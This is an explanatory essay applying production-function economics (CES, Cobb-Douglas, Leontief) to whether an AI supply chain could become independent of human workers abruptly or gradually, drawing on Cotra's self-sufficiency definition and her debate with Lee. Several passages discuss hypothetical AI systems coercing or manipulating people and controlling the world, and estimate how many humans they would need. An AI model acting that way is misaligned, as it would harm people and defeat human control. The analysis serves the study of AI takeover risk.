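# Elasticity of substitution between machine and human work, and whether AI could become independent of people abruptly

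## AI's dependence on people and the elasticity of substitution

AI systems depend on industries that people operate. Miners dig the quartz for silicon wafers, technicians keep chip factories working, and crews maintain the power plants and the buildings that house the chips. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed a definition of when this dependence would end. A self-sufficient AI population, as she defines it, includes AI systems, their chips, the industries that make and power the chips, and robots to build and maintain those industries. It is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

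To meet this condition, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on just to avoid powering down. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. Together, these industries form the AI supply chain. The definition depends on deployment as well as capability. If people still built and repaired the power plants, AI systems capable of directing robots in the same work might still fail once the people were gone, because they would not have enough robots.

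Cotra chose this milestone because of its link to human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she does not treat dependence as a guarantee of safety. AI systems might manipulate or coerce some people into building what they lack, and they might effectively control the world while still needing people for key physical tasks.

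Cotra forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, debated this forecast with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. They also disagree about how many workers a nearly automated supply chain would still need. Cotra expects an ambiguous period before AI becomes self-sufficient, when AI systems would do most of the research and robots much of the physical work. People would still fill some gaps, and nobody would be sure "how irreplaceable the few remaining humans are".

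Since the 1930s, economists have tried to measure how replaceable a worker is, using the elasticity of substitution.

### Tasks, cost shares and essential inputs

A chip factory might have twenty tasks, where a task is a production step that either people or machines can do. Machines do eighteen of them, such as coating the wafers, exposing them to light, etching, cleaning, and carrying them between stations. Technicians do the other two, which are finding out why a machine has stopped and fixing it. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the division of labor resembles the one Lee supposes. He doesn't claim to know the industry well, but he expects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that people are there because machines break. Some of what the technicians know, such as the settings a particular machine needs, may also not be in any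 manual.

Suppose the factory spends $95 million a month on work done by machines and $5 million on technicians. The technicians' cost share, or their fraction of the total cost, is then 5 percent, although they do 10 percent of the tasks. The two shares can differ because some tasks take more time or pay more than others.

A production function is a formula for calculating output from the quantities of inputs. Here, Y is the factory's output, X is the work done by machines and H is the work done by people. In a competitive market, a firm hires technicians until one more hour of their time adds about as much value as it costs. If revenue also just covers costs, technicians' share of costs gives the effect of a small change in their hours, so 1 percent fewer technician-hours means about 0.05 percent fewer chips.

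Losing all the technicians would eventually stop production, not just reduce output by 5 percent. The machines would break down one after another with nobody to fix them, and any extra etching machines the factory bought would eventually stop too. Repair in this factory is an essential input, which means that without it output is zero, however much there is of everything else. (A production function describes output that a plant can sustain. The factory might run for days or weeks on the machines that had not yet failed.) An input can be essential even if its share of costs is small. So even if people came to account for little of the cost of the AI supply chain, that alone would not show that the supply chain could do without them.

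### What the elasticity measures

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The higher σ is, the easier it is to replace one input with the other.

Suppose the factory uses 100 machine-hours for every technician-hour, and technicians' wages then rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. The manager wants to use less technician time while making the same number of chips. If σ is 0, this is impossible, and the ratio stays at 100. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises to about 105; if σ is 1, to 110; and if σ is 2, to 121.

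The elasticity also determines how cost shares change when the wage rises. At σ = 0.5, the factory cuts technician-hours by less than the wage has risen, so spending on technicians rises relative to spending on machines. At σ = 2, it cuts them by more, so relative spending on technicians falls. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel and the shares stay the same. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A machine that can partly replace a technician may therefore still be the technician's complement, even though everyday speech would call the two substitutes.

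The price change is a way to learn about the technology. A firm that minimizes its costs adjusts its inputs until their relative price equals the rate at which one can replace the other with output unchanged. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, a reference page on the history of economic thought, defines σ by that technical rate, without referring to a market. The definition can therefore be used even if all the people have died and there are no wages to observe.

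### The CES formula and its special cases

The usual way to put σ into a production function is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

Y = [aX^ρ + (1−a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If we measure X, H and Y relative to their present amounts, all three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is then the present cost share of machine-supplied work, which is 0.95 in the chip factory. The exponent ρ, called the substitution parameter, equals (σ−1)/σ, so it is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. Wang (2016) writes the exponent as we do here, while HET Website gives it the opposite sign.

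The link between ρ and σ comes from asking how much output an extra unit of each input adds. For this formula, the contribution of one more unit of H divided by that of one more unit of X is

((1−a)/a) · (X/H)^(1−ρ).

A cost-minimizing firm sets this equal to the price of H relative to X, so X/H is proportional to that relative price raised to the power 1/(1−ρ). A one percent rise in the relative price therefore raises X/H by 1/(1−ρ) percent. This means σ = 1/(1−ρ), or equivalently ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

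Three values of σ turn the formula into something simpler.

As σ approaches 0, ρ falls toward minus infinity. Raising X and H to a very negative power makes the smaller input's term far larger than the other's, so the scarcer input dominates the sum inside the brackets and output approaches the smaller of X and H. This limit is the Leontief function, in which inputs combine in fixed proportions, as a car needs one steering wheel and four tires.

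At σ = 1, ρ is 0 and the formula as written breaks down, because it contains 1/0. Its limit is well behaved. Taking logarithms and letting ρ shrink to zero gives ln Y = a ln X + (1−a) ln H, or

Y = X^a · H^(1−a).

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input keeps a constant share of cost whatever happens to prices.

As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and the formula becomes a weighted sum, Y = aX + (1−a)H. Each unit of machine work then replaces the same amount of human work, however few people remain.

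The table applies these cases to the chip factory. Technicians' work stays at its present level while machine work increases tenfold, a hundredfold, and without limit. The numbers are illustrative and calculated from the formula with a = 0.95.

| σ | ρ | Output, X = 10 | Output, X = 100 | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
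| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 8.9 | 79.4 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 91.2 | none |
| Infinite (addition) | 1 | 9.6 | 95.1 | none |

When σ is below 1, total output has a limit that adding machines cannot raise. Repair is then a weak link, a task that limits total output because tasks are complements. The rows from 0.5 downward differ little when machine work has grown tenfold, but they differ greatly when it has grown a hundredfold. The elasticity matters most when the proportions of the inputs change greatly from their starting values.

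Growth economists also found that σ can have little effect on predicted output. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, reports a calculation based on the economist Richard Nelson's work. Between 1947 and 1960, capital grew about 3 percent a year faster than the labor force, yet assuming σ = 0.5 instead of σ = 1 changes the predicted growth of output over that period by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove suggests that σ may matter much more over long periods, or when capital grows much faster than labor. It may therefore matter much more if human work falls to zero, since that is the largest possible change in the proportions.

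If σ is below 1, H^ρ grows without bound as human work H approaches zero, and output falls to zero. Output also falls to zero in the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1, because H is one of the factors multiplied together. Human work is therefore essential whenever σ is 1 or less. If σ is above 1, the machine term remains when H is zero, so there is still some output.

This result warrants a little caution because it assumes that σ is constant. In general, σ can differ from one mix of inputs to another, as HET Website points out. The CES function applies the same σ to replacing a factory's first technician and its last, though the first could well be much easier to replace.

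### Where the functions came from

The particular forms have histories that bear on how much to read into them.

The Cobb-Douglas function originated in a chart by the economist Paul Douglas, who was lecturing at Amherst College in the spring of 1927. He had plotted employment, fixed capital and output in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper, and the output curve generally ran between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way from labor up to capital. Douglas (1967) recalls in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* that he asked a friend in the mathematics faculty, Charles Cobb, for a function that would measure what each input contributed. Cobb suggested the product form as a first approximation, and fitting it to the data gave an exponent of about 0.75 for labor, leaving 0.25 for capital. Under perfect competition those exponents should equal each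 input's share of income, and separate income studies put labor's share of value added in manufacturing at 74.1 percent for 1909–19.

Economists were unimpressed, and Douglas recalled that two critics recommended throwing the work away. He credited the formula to the English economist Philip Wicksteed, while Biddle (2012), in *Retrospectives*, traces it to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. According to Biddle, the 1927 work was new because it used the formula to estimate the relation between inputs and output from statistics. The formula sets σ to 1, and nobody had measured that value beforehand.

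The assumption of fixed proportions has a similar history. Wassily Leontief began building tables of the American economy at Harvard in 1932, recording what each industry bought from every other. To make predictions from the tables, he assumed that an industry's use of any input equals a fixed coefficient times its output. Kohli (2001), in *The Leontief-BLS partnership*, quotes him explaining that he chose so simple a form because its parameters "must be ascertainable on the basis of available statistical information". He also thought the assumption was roughly true. In *Input-Output Economics*, Leontief (1951) argued that car makers' purchases reflect "relatively inflexible engineering considerations" or equally inflexible customs, so the steel and glass that went into $1,000 worth of cars in 1939 could be used to estimate demand in other years.

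The method had a notable success in 1945, when analysts used the 1939 table to project that full employment in 1950 would require at least 98 million tons of steel ingots, while some in the industry expected much less. Actual production in 1950 was 96.8 million tons, at the limit of capacity. But the analysts had adjusted some coefficients by hand to allow for the change from steam to diesel locomotives, and no input vanished from the economy they were forecasting. According to the reference site Econlib, most economists remain cautious about such tables because of abundant evidence that proportions are not fixed.

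John Hicks introduced the elasticity in 1932, after these two efforts and before the formula that joined them, to measure how easily an input whose quantity changes can replace the others. Joan Robinson arrived at it independently in 1933. For decades afterward, applied economists mostly assumed its value. Lau, in *Professor Kenneth J. Arrow and the Theory of Production*, names the Leontief and Cobb-Douglas functions as the two most popular assumptions up to 1961, which means economists commonly took σ to be either 0 or 1.

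In that year Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency". They argued from data that neither assumption held, that σ varies between industries and economies, and that it has to be estimated. They also showed that if σ does not change with relative prices, the production function must have the CES form, a result Arrow and Solow had each derived separately. Nerlove lists earlier uses of the function by Solow and Trevor Swan in 1956 and possibly one by Dickinson in 1954, and Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, treats it as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery. As the CES function displaced the Cobb-Douglas function, Leontief attributed the older function's long use to "its convenient simplicity", which could also explain his own choice of function.

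After 1961, the value of σ was an empirical question, and technology could change it. In 2017, Lau suggested that AI and robots, both forms of capital, might push the elasticity between capital and labor above 1 in some industries. Researchers disagree about the measured values.

### The question in exact form

Cotra's ambiguous period can now be described more precisely. Let the automated share, β, be the fraction of tasks in the AI supply chain that machines can do, and let Y₀(β) be the output that machines could sustain by themselves if all human work stopped (H = 0) at that level of automation. Y₀ is zero when β is 0, and by the time β reaches 1, losing human work does not reduce output. AI becomes self-sufficient once Y₀(β) is enough to replace what wears out and leave something over for growth. The remaining question is whether Y₀ stays at or near zero until machines take over the very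 last tasks and then jumps, or climbs steadily while people are still doing much of the work.

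## How much output survives when human work is withdrawn

Y₀ is the output that remains after all human work stops. One way to find it is to withdraw people in stages while the machines keep doing the same amount of work. Let h be the fraction of human work that remains, so h is 1 today and 0 when nobody is working. Let s be people's share of costs today, which is 5 percent in the chip factory.

### The formulas and an example

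In the CES function, the weight on machine work is now 1−s. With X = 1 and H = h, output as a fraction of its present level is

Y = [(1−s) + s·h^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The Cobb-Douglas function becomes Y = h^s, because the machine term is 1 raised to a power. The Leontief function becomes Y = h, because output equals the scarcer input, which is now human work.

If h falls all the way to zero, so does output when σ is 1 or less. When σ is above 1, h^ρ disappears and output settles at

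Y = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table applies these formulas to the chip factory. The numbers are illustrative, and today's output is 1.

| Human work left | σ = 2 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0 (Leontief) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
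| One millionth | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 |
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At σ = 0.5, losing half of the technicians' work reduces the factory's output by only 5 percent, but losing 99 percent of it reduces output by 83 percent. The losses speed up because technicians become more valuable as they become scarcer. If a competitive market still set their pay, their share of costs would rise from 5 percent to 84 percent as their work fell to 1 percent of its original level. At σ = 2, their share would fall to about half a percent. Under Cobb-Douglas, it would stay at 5 percent, so each further 1 percent cut in technician-hours would reduce output by about 0.05 percent, however few technicians remained.

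*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides a justification for describing all human tasks with one number, h, even though the chip factory has two such tasks and a real supply chain has thousands. The paper models an economy in which output depends on many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and shows that output can be rewritten as a CES function of total machine work and total human work. The human tasks then enter the formula through their combined share of costs.

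Their result assumes that firms divide workers among tasks in the most productive way. If the set of human tasks is fixed, every task then loses the same proportion of its workers. A real withdrawal could be less even. If the remaining 1 percent of technicians could all find a fault but none could fix it, a factory whose tasks are complements would make nothing, and the 0.17 in the table would be far too high.

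The formulas also hold machine work constant, although machines wear out and automation can spread to new tasks.

### The dividing line at σ = 1

In the bottom row of the table, where no human work remains, the Cobb-Douglas function gives zero output, just as the Leontief function does, even though its results in the rows for 90 and 50 percent are almost the same as those for σ = 2. An economist who assumes Cobb-Douglas is therefore assuming that if every human died, AI systems could not keep running any supply chain in which people had still been doing some of the work.

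Almost no output survives when σ is only slightly above 1. If human work has a cost share of 5 percent, withdrawing all of it leaves 0.6 percent of output at σ = 1.01, 57 percent at σ = 1.1, 86 percent at σ = 1.5 and 90 percent at σ = 2. Even if machine and human work are perfect substitutes, 5 percent of output is lost.

The amount of output that survives also depends heavily on people's share of costs. If people accounted for half of all costs, a σ of 2 would leave 25 percent of output, and a σ of 1.1 would leave about 0.05 percent. So an estimate of σ slightly above 1 would not show that enough output would survive to replace what wears out.

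### How few people could be enough

Suppose ten million people work in the AI supply chain and account for 5 percent of its costs. If all but ten of them disappeared, a Cobb-Douglas production function implies that output would fall by half.

The human requirement is the amount of human work needed to keep output at a given level. For half of present output, it would be zero at σ = 2, about ten people at σ = 1, 480,000 at σ = 0.5, 1.5 million at σ = 0.3, and five million at σ = 0 (Leontief).

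Under Cobb-Douglas, people are therefore formally essential but negligible in practice. This distinction matters in the scenarios Cotra describes, in which AI systems manipulate or coerce some people into doing work the systems cannot do themselves. AI systems that needed ten people would fail her test of self-sufficiency, but that need would hardly restrain them if they already controlled the world. Needing half a million skilled workers might restrain them, because those workers would have to be fed, trained and replaced as they aged, and could collectively refuse to work.

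The large gap between σ = 1 and σ = 0.5 comes from how much output one person can support. When σ is below 1, output per unit of human work cannot exceed the ceiling described earlier, which is 20 times today's level if σ is 0.5 and 3.6 times if σ is 0.3. Once the remaining workers are close to that ceiling, halving their number roughly halves output. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), each of the ten remaining workers supports 500,000 times as much output as a worker does today.

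### Why small withdrawals reveal little

It is hard to estimate σ by watching what happens when a few people leave, because under nearly all the functions a small withdrawal reduces output by almost the same amount. If the chip factory loses a tenth of its technician-hours, output falls to 99.49 percent of its former level at σ = 2 and to 99.41 percent at σ = 0.3. To tell these cases apart, an economist would have to measure output to better than a tenth of a percent and rule out every other cause of a change that small.

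An approximation for small changes shows why:

ln Y ≈ s·ln h + ½·ρ·s(1−s)·(ln h)²

The first term contains only the cost share. The elasticity enters through ρ in the second term, which is tiny when h is close to 1 because it contains the square of a small number. When human work is cut by a tenth, the first term is about −0.005, and the second is between −0.0006 and 0.0001 for the values of σ just mentioned.

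The exception is Leontief production, which uses inputs in fixed proportions. With no technicians to spare, a 10 percent cut in their hours would then reduce output by 10 percent, an obvious loss. The effect would be smaller but still detectable for values of σ very close to zero. At σ = 0.05, for example, the same cut would reduce output by about 1.5 percent. So if a factory loses a tenth of its technicians and hardly slows down, that is evidence against strictly fixed proportions, but little evidence that the factory could run without technicians.

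Economists usually estimate σ from prices and cost shares, which respond more visibly than output does. But like output, they mostly reflect how substitution works near the proportions that firms have used.

In a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979), Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that whether production could do without an input depends on how σ behaves as that input approaches zero. Substitution might be easy today and become very hard later, or it might be hard until scarcity pushes firms into a completely different technology. Stiglitz was writing about oil and minerals, but the same two possibilities exist for the last technicians in a chip factory. Robots may take over the simple repairs and leave the ones that need unusual skill, or engineers may redesign the factory so that nobody has to repair anything by hand.

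### The debate over exhaustible resources

Economists worked out much of this logic in the 1970s, when the input they feared losing was natural resources. In 1972 the report *The Limits to Growth* suggested that resource depletion and pollution could cause a collapse. Robert Solow, who had helped develop the CES function, read it and decided to find out what economic theory implied about the problem. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) traces the dispute that followed over the next 25 years.

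The same 1974 issue of the *Review of Economic Studies* contained models by Solow, by Stiglitz, and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. Dasgupta and Heal classified resources by σ, here the elasticity of substitution between a resource and capital such as machines and buildings. A resource is essential if σ is 1 or less, the same threshold as for human work.

When σ is below 1, each barrel of oil can support only a limited amount of output, even with unlimited capital. A finite stock of oil then yields only a finite total output over all of time, so no constant level of consumption can last forever, whereas a constant level can be sustained when σ is above 1. Solow regarded both outcomes as foregone conclusions. His "interesting case" was a resource that production cannot do without but whose productivity has no upper limit, which led him to the Cobb-Douglas function.

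He wrote it as Q = K^α·R^β·L^γ, where Q is output, K is capital, R is the yearly use of the resource, L is labor, and the exponents add up to 1. He showed that, with a constant population and no technical progress, a positive level of consumption can last forever if and only if α is greater than β. In a competitive economy, this means capital must earn a larger share of income than the resource does.

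To see where the condition comes from, suppose that people invest the same amount every year and that capital never wears out. Capital then grows roughly in proportion to time, t. As it grows, yearly use of the resource can fall in proportion to t^(−α/β) while output stays constant. If α/β is greater than 1, yearly use falls fast enough that the total over all future years is finite, so a large enough stock will cover it. Otherwise, the total grows without limit and any stock eventually runs out.

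Solow's result depends heavily on the assumption that capital never wears out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) found that it no longer holds once capital decays at a constant rate. If a fixed fraction of all machines must be replaced each year, a constant output can maintain only a limited number of machines. Capital then stops growing, so resource use can't keep falling and the resource runs out.

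Stiglitz's 1974 model added technical progress, which can offset a shrinking input even without more capital. If each barrel of oil becomes 3 percent more productive every year, the economy can use 3 percent less oil every year without producing less. AI tools could do the same for human work by helping each technician repair more machines. In the withdrawal formulas, h would then stand for the technicians' effective work, which could hold steady while their number fell. But if no technicians remained, h would be zero however good the tools were.

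Some evidence supported optimism. Solow and Stiglitz, according to Couix, relied on estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that suggested an elasticity above 1. Stiglitz also looked at the share of national income paid for scarce resources, which should rise sharply if σ is well below 1. He saw few dramatic shifts of this kind over the previous hundred years. Land's share had once been as high as half, but it had fallen far below that even though there were many more people per acre.

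But Stiglitz acknowledged that these facts could reflect easy substitution or better farming that increased the effective supply of land. Pessimists could also reply that σ declines as a resource runs short. He knew of no convincing test of this, and he suspected that the statistical errors would be large enough for both sides to go on arguing.

### The objection from physics

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who had come to believe that his discipline ignored thermodynamics, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In his comments on Stiglitz's chapter, he argued that workers and machines are the agents of production, and resources are the materials they transform. More or better machines can reduce wasted material, but they cannot replace the material itself. He conceded that a design that needs less matter or energy can sometimes provide the same service, but insisted that this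 too has a limit.

His former student Herman Daly revived the argument in 1997. In the Solow-Stiglitz version of production, he wrote, a cook needs some flour, sugar and eggs, but could make the cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. He again distinguished ingredients from equipment in Resilience's *What is the limiting factor?* (2012), writing that a customer who finds a machine screw in a can of soup has grounds to sue because the machines that make soup are not supposed to become part of it.

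One of Georgescu-Roegen's weaker objections was that building more capital would itself use up resources. Couix points out that Solow's model already accounts for this. The extra capital comes out of production, which uses the resource, and resource productivity rises fast enough to compensate. The objection therefore depends on resource productivity having a limit. Such a limit is hard to dispute when output is measured in kilograms, since a kilogram of cake can't be made from a gram of ingredients.

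The journal *Ecological Economics* invited Solow and Stiglitz to respond to Daly. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered that economists measure output by the value of its services, not its weight. He noted that a soda can contained far less aluminum than a few years earlier, and that a calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced many pounds of machinery. He also wrote that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, and that economists write them as if they extended to infinity, "but no one takes these limits seriously". Solow likewise dismissed the law of entropy as having no immediate practical importance for modeling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly replied that the law has ordinary consequences. For example, nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice.

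The journal's editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (1997), said the replies "seemed to raise more questions than they answered" and introduced another round of commentaries. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz never explained what physical process would let productivity rise without limit, and their critics never showed how a limit on mass or energy would limit economic value.

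### Whether the objection applies to human work

A technician acts on the materials in a chip but does not become part of it, so the conservation of mass sets no minimum on the amount of human work in a chip factory. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly classed workers and machines together as agents. In *Not Production, Not Consumption, but Transformation*, an essay for CASSE, which advocates a steady-state economy, Daly called substitution between agents and materials "very limited". But he accepted that one agent can replace another to some degree. Replacing a technician with a robot is a substitution of this kind, so their argument gives no reason to think it impossible. Robots need metal and electricity, so physical limits would still constrain how large an AI supply chain could grow, even if it needed no people.

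Human work also differs from oil in that using it today does not use it up. Solow's condition on α and β arises because a finite stock has to last forever, which forces yearly use toward zero. Ten surviving technicians could work every year until they grew old.

The replies from Solow and Stiglitz do not fully apply here either. Stiglitz could reasonably set aside the limiting case in a model of oil use over 50 years, because the world would still have some oil at the end. If everyone died, human work would fall to zero at once, which is the limiting case that Cotra's definition covers. Measuring output by its value also helps less, because a power plant with a broken turbine needs a working part, whatever the part would have sold for. The AI supply chain could economize by making simpler or more durable products, but it would still have to make enough of them to keep running.

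It is still fair to ask how a vanishing input could support so much output. At the chip factory's cost shares, Cobb-Douglas implies that doubling machine work would let the factory make the same number of chips with 1/524,000 of its technicians, which is about as implausible as Daly's cake. Suppose the factory has 1,000 machines, each of which breaks down once a month and takes a technician two hours to fix. It needs 2,000 technician-hours a month, and doubling the machines would raise that to 4,000. More reliable machines and quicker diagnosis would reduce the hours, much as better design reduced the aluminum in a soda can. But as long as some repairs require a person, there is a limit to how many machines one person can keep running. A σ below 1 is therefore more plausible than Cobb-Douglas for a fixed set of tasks that only people can do.

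That limit holds only while machines can't do the repairs. A robot that could do them all would eliminate the need for technicians, whereas no improvement in canning equipment could make a metal can without metal.

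## When independence arrives at a threshold and when it arrives gradually

Every calculation so far has kept the division of tasks between people and machines fixed. In the chip factory, machines might first learn to find faults and later to fix them, raising the automated share β from 90 to 100 percent. Y₀, the output without people, and the human requirement both measure how much the AI supply chain depends on people. For the same σ, Y₀ can jump at the very end of this rise while the human requirement shrinks steadily throughout.

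### Output without people

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, provide a simple model for following β as it rises. Production consists of a very large number of equally important tasks, which combine through a CES function. People can do any of them, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. Where both can do a task, a unit of machine work achieves as much as a unit of human work. The automated tasks are all alike, so firms do best to spread machine work X evenly over them, which gives each one X/β. When people are scarce relative to machines, they do only the remaining tasks, and output is

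Y = [β·(X/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(H/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Now suppose that all human work stops, so H is 0. If σ is above 1, the human term disappears and the rest simplifies to

Y₀ = X·β^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 1 or less, Y₀ is zero for every β below 1. The table gives Y₀ as a fraction of what the same machines would produce if they could do every task.

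| Automated share | σ = 2 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 1.1 | σ = 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 2, each additional task that machines take over adds the same amount to Y₀. At σ = 1.1, automating the first three-quarters of the tasks raises Y₀ very little, and nearly all of the gain comes from the last quarter. As σ falls toward 1, the final rise in Y₀ gets steeper, and at σ = 1 it becomes a jump.

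The even spread is a simplification. Jones and Tonetti let machines be better at some tasks than at others. If σ is above 1, the tasks that machines do best contribute most to Y₀. Firms probably automate many of those tasks early, so Y₀ would rise sooner than in the table, and the last tasks would add less. If σ is 1 or less, these differences in machine ability don't matter, because Y₀ is zero until machines can do every task.

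A σ above 1 is hard to believe for literal production steps, because extra coating can't make up for skipped etching. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1 between tasks, as do Korinek and Suh. Values above 1 make more sense for broad activities that serve the same purpose, such as two ways of generating electricity.

### The upkeep requirement

AI systems could keep running on much less than full output. The minimum is the upkeep requirement, which is the output an AI supply chain needs just to replace what wears out.

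Suppose that, with every task automated, the machines, buildings and chips are worth three years of output, and that 5 percent of them wear out each year. Replacing them takes 3 × 5 = 15 percent of full output. If σ is above 1, Y₀ reaches that level when β is 0.15^(σ−1), which is 0.15 at σ = 2, 0.62 at σ = 1.25 and 0.83 at σ = 1.1. If σ is 1 or less, Y₀ reaches it only when β reaches 1. So even when Y₀ rises smoothly, there is a threshold for survival that depends on σ.

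A smaller AI population would not lower the threshold, because halving the number of machines would halve both their upkeep and their output. Whatever its size, the stock keeps shrinking if output falls short of upkeep and can keep growing if output exceeds it.

But the change at the threshold need not be large. Suppose σ is 1.1 and the machines reinvest everything they make. If people died when β was 0.8, the stock of machines would shrink by 1.4 percent a year and halve in about fifty years. At β = 0.9, it would grow by 6.6 percent a year and double in about eleven years. At β = 1, which is full automation, it would grow by 28 percent a year. If σ were 1 or less, the supply chain would produce nothing without people at β = 0.99 but could grow by 28 percent a year at β = 1.

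Before anyone died, no one could tell from the supply chain's output that it had crossed the threshold, because people would still be doing their share of the tasks and production would continue as before.

Faster wear raises the threshold. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI systems at about five to seven years. If everything in the supply chain wore out in six years, upkeep would take half of full output, and the thresholds would be 0.50, 0.84 and 0.93. Power plants and buildings last much longer than chips, so the right figure for the whole supply chain is probably somewhere in between.

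Growth economists found the same dividing line when they asked whether a country that saves more can grow faster forever. John Pitchford answered this question in a 1960 article, included in Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky's *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (2004). He replaced the Cobb-Douglas function in a standard growth model with one that allowed any σ. When σ is above 1, output per unit of capital cannot fall below a certain floor, however much capital each worker has. If the country saves enough, capital and output then grow faster than the labor force indefinitely, and labor's contribution to output becomes negligible. When σ is 1 or less, there is no such floor, so capital that keeps outgrowing the labor force adds less and less to output, and growth eventually slows to the labor force's growth rate.

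Pitchford's floor is what capital could produce with no workers, so it corresponds to Y₀. He left out wear and tear, but in an AI supply chain without people, the floor has to cover upkeep instead of keeping pace with a growing labor force.

Olivier de La Grandville showed in 1989 that the elasticity itself contributes to growth. Other things being equal, a higher σ expands what an economy can produce (La Grandville 2016). It also raises the output machines could produce alone, so for any upkeep requirement there is a critical σ above which they could keep going without people. Suppose upkeep takes 15 percent of present output. At the chip factory's cost shares, where people account for 5 percent, the critical σ is about 1.03 by the withdrawal formula. If people accounted for half of all costs, it would be about 1.58. When people's share of costs is small, the machines' ability to keep going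 without people depends almost entirely on whether σ is above 1.

### How many people the last tasks need

If some people survive, the human requirement matters instead. Suppose again that the supply chain employs ten million people, who account for 5 percent of its costs, but that AI systems want to keep only 20 percent of present output, a little more than upkeep requires. With the machines unchanged, they would need 20 percent of the former human work (two million people) if σ is 0 (Leontief), 5.6 percent (560,000 people) if σ is 0.3, and 1.2 percent (about 120,000 people) if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 (Cobb-Douglas), they would need about 10^−14 of it, or one person working for less than a second a year.

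The formula assumes that human work can be divided without limit. But a person can be in only one place at a time, knows only a few trades, and needs time to walk to a broken machine. Once the formula calls for less than one worker per site or per skill, it no longer describes a supply chain that could exist.

These figures hold β fixed. As β rises, the human requirement falls for a different reason, which is that fewer tasks are left for people to do. In Korinek and Suh's model, if σ is below 1 and machines are so plentiful that adding more makes no difference, the human requirement is (1−β)^(1/(1−σ)) of the workforce that would produce the same output by hand. The table applies this formula, with illustrative numbers, to a supply chain that would need ten million people if they did all the work.

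| Automated share | σ = 0 (Leontief) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 million | 3.7 million | 2.5 million |
| 90% | 1 million | 370,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 520 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Output without people is zero in every row but the last. So for any σ below 1, AI systems would abruptly gain the ability to keep producing if everyone died, but the number of people they would have to control would fall gradually.

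Cotra and Lee disagreed about this number. Cotra asked whether a thousand people doing unskilled physical work might be enough, if they wore head cameras and AI systems told them what to do through earpieces. Lee thought it would take tens of millions. He argued that if the systems lacked only a thousand human bodies, they could manage with robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. Cotra said she was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing the remaining work, as they do in factories that are almost fully automated. Lee still thought thousands would be too few, though he didn't know whether it would take millions or hundreds of millions.

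His main reason was that miners, loggers, and the technicians who climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect fiber-optic cables work in scattered places. A robot may be able to do 99 percent of such a job and still need a person for the remaining 1 percent. If the supply chain depends on a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there.

Lee's argument is about indivisibility, which the table leaves out. Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 sites and each needs one person on call day and night. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people per site, so the total is half a million, even if each works only a few minutes a day. Automating more of each job would not reduce that number until a site needed nobody at all. The total would then fall site by site, which could still be gradual.

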